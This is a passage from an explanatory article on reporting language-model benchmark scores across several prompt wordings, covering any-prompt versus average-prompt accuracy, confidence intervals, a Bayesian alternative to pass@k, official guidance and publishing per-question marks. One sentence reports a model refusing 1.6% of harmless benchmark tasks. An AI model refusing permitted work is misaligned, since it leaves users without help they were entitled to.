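| Guessing floor | 25% for one prompt or a vote, 68% for any of 4, 0.4% for all 4 |
| Replies without an answer | 0 of 20 |
| Cost | 20 replies, 6,000 generated tokens |

A model that guessed at random for every prompt would score 80% or more about half the time on a test this short, which makes the 80% much less impressive.

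The origin of the prompts matters because evaluators usually discard some. *Evalita-LLM* started with prompts from similar tasks, such as English ones, tried them on a set of development models, and replaced any prompt that none of those models could follow. This is sensible, but the final prompts therefore suit the development models and may be harder for other models.

The date matters because an evaluator who picks prompts after seeing the scores can raise even the average. In the earlier example of ten equally good prompts and 200 questions, keeping the four highest-scoring prompts would make their average about 1.4 points too high. The best prompt's score is inflated in the same way. In both cases, the evaluator can correct this by measuring the score on questions that weren't used to choose the prompts.

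### Which score to put in the headline

The headline score should match the claim.

| Claim | Headline score | Made-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who asks once, in their own words, will get a right answer this often | Average-prompt accuracy, with the range | 45% (40% to 60%) |
| An application with one fixed prompt will be right this often | Accuracy of that prompt on fresh questions | Not measured |
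| A program that takes the most common of four answers will be right this often | Majority vote | 40% |
| Someone who can check four answers will find a right one this often | Any-prompt success | 80% |
| The model is right this often under every wording tested | All-prompt success | 20% |

For a safety test, the main result can be the share of requests that produced at least one unsafe reply, reported with the number of tries.

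An accurate report would say, "At least one of four prompts produced the right answer on 80% of the questions. Average accuracy with a single prompt was 45%, and random guessing would score 68% under the any-of-four rule." Writing only "The model reaches 80% accuracy" would mislead most readers, who would assume that the model gave one answer to each question.

It would be false to write "With the right prompt, the model reaches 80% accuracy," because no prompt scored above 60%. The evaluator could write, "The model answered 60% of the questions correctly with the best of four prompts, which we chose using the same questions." In a chart or title with no room for a full sentence, "80% (any of 4 prompts)" is enough to prevent the worst misreading.

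"Any of 4 prompts" is clearer than "pass@4" because pass@4 usually means four samples from one prompt. The number after the @ sign also may not show how many tries the model got. In *Humanity's First Exam*, "family pass@4" is the chance that at least one of 16 replies is right, because the model gets four tries at each of four prompts. An evaluator who draws ten samples from each of four prompts can write "any of 40 tries (4 prompts, 10 samples each)".

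### Single tries and consistent success side by side

*Humanity's First Exam* is a good example of how to report several scores together. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four related tasks, whose answers may differ. These are the results for four of its 18 models:

| Model | One try | Any of 16 tries | All of 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
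| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The strongest and weakest models score almost the same in the middle column but differ by 74 points in the last. A reader can't work out the last column from the first. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every try, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does much better because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

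The "all" score is very strict. The researchers drew six replies to each prompt and calculated the chance that four picked at random from each prompt's six would all be right. If one of a family's 24 replies is wrong, the family's score falls from 1 to 1/3, because four replies picked at random from the affected prompt's six exclude the wrong one only a third of the time.

Such a strict score is also sensitive to replies that contain no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of cases, which lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. The researchers reasonably count refusals as failures, since the tasks are harmless, but they also report them separately, which lets readers see how much of the shortfall comes from wrong answers.

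### Resampling the questions

A different set of questions would have given somewhat different scores. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how different. For the made-up test, the evaluator draws five questions at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculates each score. One draw might contain Q1 once, Q3 twice and Q5 twice, which gives an any-prompt success of 60%. After thousands of draws, the range of the middle 95% of values for each score serves as its 95% interval.

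This interval runs from 40% to 100% for any-prompt success and from 15% to 80% for average-prompt accuracy. Five questions are far too few for a useful estimate, but readers can't tell that from the figures of 80% and 45% alone.

When resampling questions to compute a confidence interval, the evaluator must keep all the replies to each question together. Replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so ten prompts on 200 questions don't give 2,000 independent observations. If each prompt has an accuracy of 70% and the correlation between prompts is 0.75, the standard error of the average is 2.9 points. Treating the 2,000 replies as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 point and make the interval far too narrow.

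The same rule applies to larger groups. *Humanity's First Exam* resamples whole families, so the four related prompts stay together. The bootstrap fails when a model succeeds on every family, because every resample then scores 100% and the interval has no width. The paper therefore uses the Wilson interval, another standard formula, for the any-of-16 score. For a perfect score on 136 families, it gives 97.3% to 100%.

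To compare two models, the evaluator should test them on the same questions and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores. In the earlier example, at least one of five prompts succeeded on 74% of the questions for the old model and 78% for the new one. Suppose there were 500 questions, of which both models solved 350, only the new one solved 40, only the old one solved 20, and neither solved 90. The new model leads by 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7. Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat the tests as unrelated and would get an interval of about −1 to 9. The paired interval is narrower because the 440 questions on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between their scores.

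### When the claim covers other questions or prompts

The right interval depends on what the evaluator is claiming. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Among the 22 models NIST tested, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

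The bootstrap intervals above are for generalized accuracy. If the claim covers only the five questions and four prompts in the made-up test, the 80% needs no interval, because rerunning the test with greedy decoding would give the same replies, apart from small hardware effects.

Resampling only the questions shows how the model might do on new questions with the same four prompts. If the claim is about users who write their own prompts, the four prompts are also a sample. If prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of prompts alone gives the average over four randomly chosen prompts a standard error of 2.5 points, which adding more questions won't reduce.

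For average-prompt accuracy, the evaluator can resample the prompts as well as the questions, using the same resampled prompts for every question. With four prompts, this is only a rough guide, and it assumes that the prompts resemble what users would write.

Redrawing the prompts with replacement underestimates any-prompt success. Four draws from four prompts usually include a repeat, which adds no new chance of success. In the made-up test, any-prompt success would average 67% over such draws, although the actual score is 80%.

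A better method is to write more than K prompts and recalculate the score with each one left out in turn. At K = 2, the made-up test scores 60% on average over all pairs of prompts. Leaving out only A or only B raises this average to 66.7%, while leaving out only C or only D lowers it to 53.3%. The jackknife formula converts these differences into a standard error of about 12 points from the choice of prompts. At K = 4 there is no spare prompt, so the results can't show how well four other prompts would have done.

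### More questions or more replies

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate the uncertainty that more replies can reduce from the part that they can't. In their model, each question has its own chance of a right reply, and these chances vary between questions with mean μ and variance σ². With n questions and k replies to each, the variance of the average score is

(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

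The first part comes from random sampling of replies and shrinks as k grows. The second comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only as n grows. (The researchers call each test question a "prompt", so their "between-prompt variance" is variation between questions, not between wordings.)

With 200 questions whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error is 3.5 points with one reply per question, 2.4 with five, and 2.1 with fifty. More replies cannot bring it below 2.0.

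Zhang and colleagues drew 50 replies per question from four models on four benchmarks. On one set of reasoning problems, this halved the standard error for Ministral 8B, from 1.82 to 0.91 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of 12,187 questions, the best and worst single runs differed by 10.0 points. Independent random sampling should produce a gap of at most about 2 points among 50 runs on that many questions, so something else probably affected some of the runs. An average over all 50 would hide this, which is a good reason to publish each run's score.

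NIST also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is valid. Their results on individual questions were more consistent on the table task, so extra tries would probably raise the any-prompt score more on the argument task.

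### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

To estimate a model's chance of success on a single try, Hariri and colleagues start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each question. After c right replies out of n, the estimate for that question becomes

(c + 1)/(n + 2)

A question with no correct replies out of four gets an estimated success rate of 1/6 instead of 0, since four failures don't prove that the model always fails. The overall score is the average of these estimates across questions. The method also gives a credible interval (a range that contains the true value with a stated probability) without resampling.

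If we treat the four prompts in the made-up test as four random tries, the Bayesian score is 46.7%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 61%. The bootstrap interval for the average was much wider, 15% to 80%, because it also allowed for a different choice of questions. The Bayesian interval applies only to these five questions, so it describes what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

To test how stable the rankings are, Hariri and colleagues drew 80 replies per question from each of 11 models on four maths competitions. They ranked the models by the Bayesian score after all 80 replies, then measured how many replies each method needed before its ranking matched this one and stopped changing. The Bayesian score needed an average of 44 replies per question on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. On AIME 2025, the Bayesian ranking didn't reliably settle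 within 80 replies according to the main text, though a figure caption counts it as a success.

This test favours the Bayesian score because the target ranking uses the same score. The order of two models can also change as k grows, so a pass@k ranking may differ from the target because it measures something else. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to rank models by pass@k when comparing how often they succeed on one try.

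Hariri and colleagues prove that, with their equal starting assumption, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy, so the improvement in stability doesn't come from the Bayesian method itself. The method does add a useful interval. When the researchers let models share a rank if the difference between them was too uncertain, 20 models on AIME 2025 fell into only 11 ranks. In a simulation with 30 questions and two models whose true accuracies were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 tries per question put the better model first only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 tries.

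They also suggest not declaring a winner when the intervals of two models overlap. This rule is stricter than necessary. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.8 points, but a gap of about 5.5 points is already significant at the 5% level. Reporting an interval for the difference between the scores avoids this problem.

A leaderboard of single-try accuracy could easily adopt the Bayesian score. But a programmer who will run ten programs through a test suite still needs to know the chance that at least one works, which pass@10 estimates.

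### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover setting objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft lists the number of trials per test item among the scoring settings and advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. The draft also warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis doesn't cover.

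The Princeton researchers say that the guide treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Their reason is that, of two models with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks, which a developer can find and work around, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They also recommend testing reworded prompts and reporting how much performance changes.

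*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific official advice. The Network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The document notes that pass@k, a majority vote and an average over trials measure different things. It recommends that evaluators report which one they used, along with the number of trials, the prompt templates, the sampling settings and a measure of uncertainty.

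Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on questions that don't count toward the final score. The guidance suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It refers readers to the UK AI Security Institute's protocol for details. On a 200-question benchmark, this split leaves 40 to 60 questions for the final score, and a score of 70% on 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute numbers of questions matter more. An evaluator with a small benchmark and few prompts to choose from should probably keep more questions for the final score.

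This advice covers most of the rows in the reporting table. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discusses pass@k in terms of attempts and trials, without distinguishing repeated samples of one prompt from different wordings of it. An evaluator could follow the advice and still label an any-prompt score "pass@4", so it helps to also report the number of prompts and the number of tries per prompt.

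### Publishing the marks

The simplest way to let readers check a result is to publish the mark for every question under every prompt. Anyone with the twenty 1s and 0s from the made-up test can calculate the average, best-prompt, any-prompt and all-prompt scores, and the expected score for any smaller K. They can also redo the bootstrap, drop a prompt they consider unfair, or compare the model with another on the same questions. Without the marks, a reader who wants a different score has to guess how the successes overlap.

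Readers also need the model's answers to recalculate a majority vote. If publishing them would reveal a private test, the evaluator can replace each distinct answer to a question with an arbitrary code, and readers can still count the votes. If the model had several tries per prompt, the file needs a separate entry for each try.

Some researchers already share results for each question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is a table of right and wrong marks for 19 models on 1,792 very difficult benchmark questions. Only 39% of the cells contain a result, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the questions both answered. The table is useful for comparing models and estimating question difficulty, but it has no separate entries for different prompts, so it can't show how much a model's results depend on wording.

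### Cost and clutter

Asking every question in ten wordings costs about ten times as much as asking it in one, which is a serious objection when replies are long. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens per reply and GPT-6.2 Astra used 204, though the two companies count tokens differently. At Gemini 4 Neon's average, six replies to each of 544 prompts come to about 32 million tokens.

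An evaluator can estimate average-prompt accuracy by picking one of the ten prompts at random for each question, which takes no more replies than an ordinary test. If each prompt is 70% accurate and the correlation between any two prompts' results is 0.75, the standard error with 1,000 questions is 1.4 percentage points. Running all ten prompts on every question would reduce it only to 1.3.

Any-prompt and all-prompt success require K replies per question, but a random subset of the questions may be enough. Running ten prompts on 200 of the 1,000 questions, and one random prompt on each of the other 800, takes 2,800 replies instead of 10,000. If nobody has a checker and the claim isn't about consistency, the evaluator can leave both scores out. The PromptEval method of Polo and colleagues can estimate the spread of accuracy across many templates from a small fraction of the replies.

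The evaluator already knows much of what goes in the table: K, the number of tries per prompt, where the prompts came from and when the choice became final. The guessing floor takes one line of arithmetic.

The main text needs only the headline score, its interval and a phrase such as "average of 4 prompts" or "any of 4 prompts". If the headline is an any-prompt score, average-prompt accuracy should appear next to it, because readers will otherwise mistake the higher figure for ordinary accuracy. The full table can go in an appendix and the marks for individual answers in a separate file. For 1,000 questions, ten prompts and five tries per prompt, that file would hold 50,000 marks and take up about 100 kilobytes.
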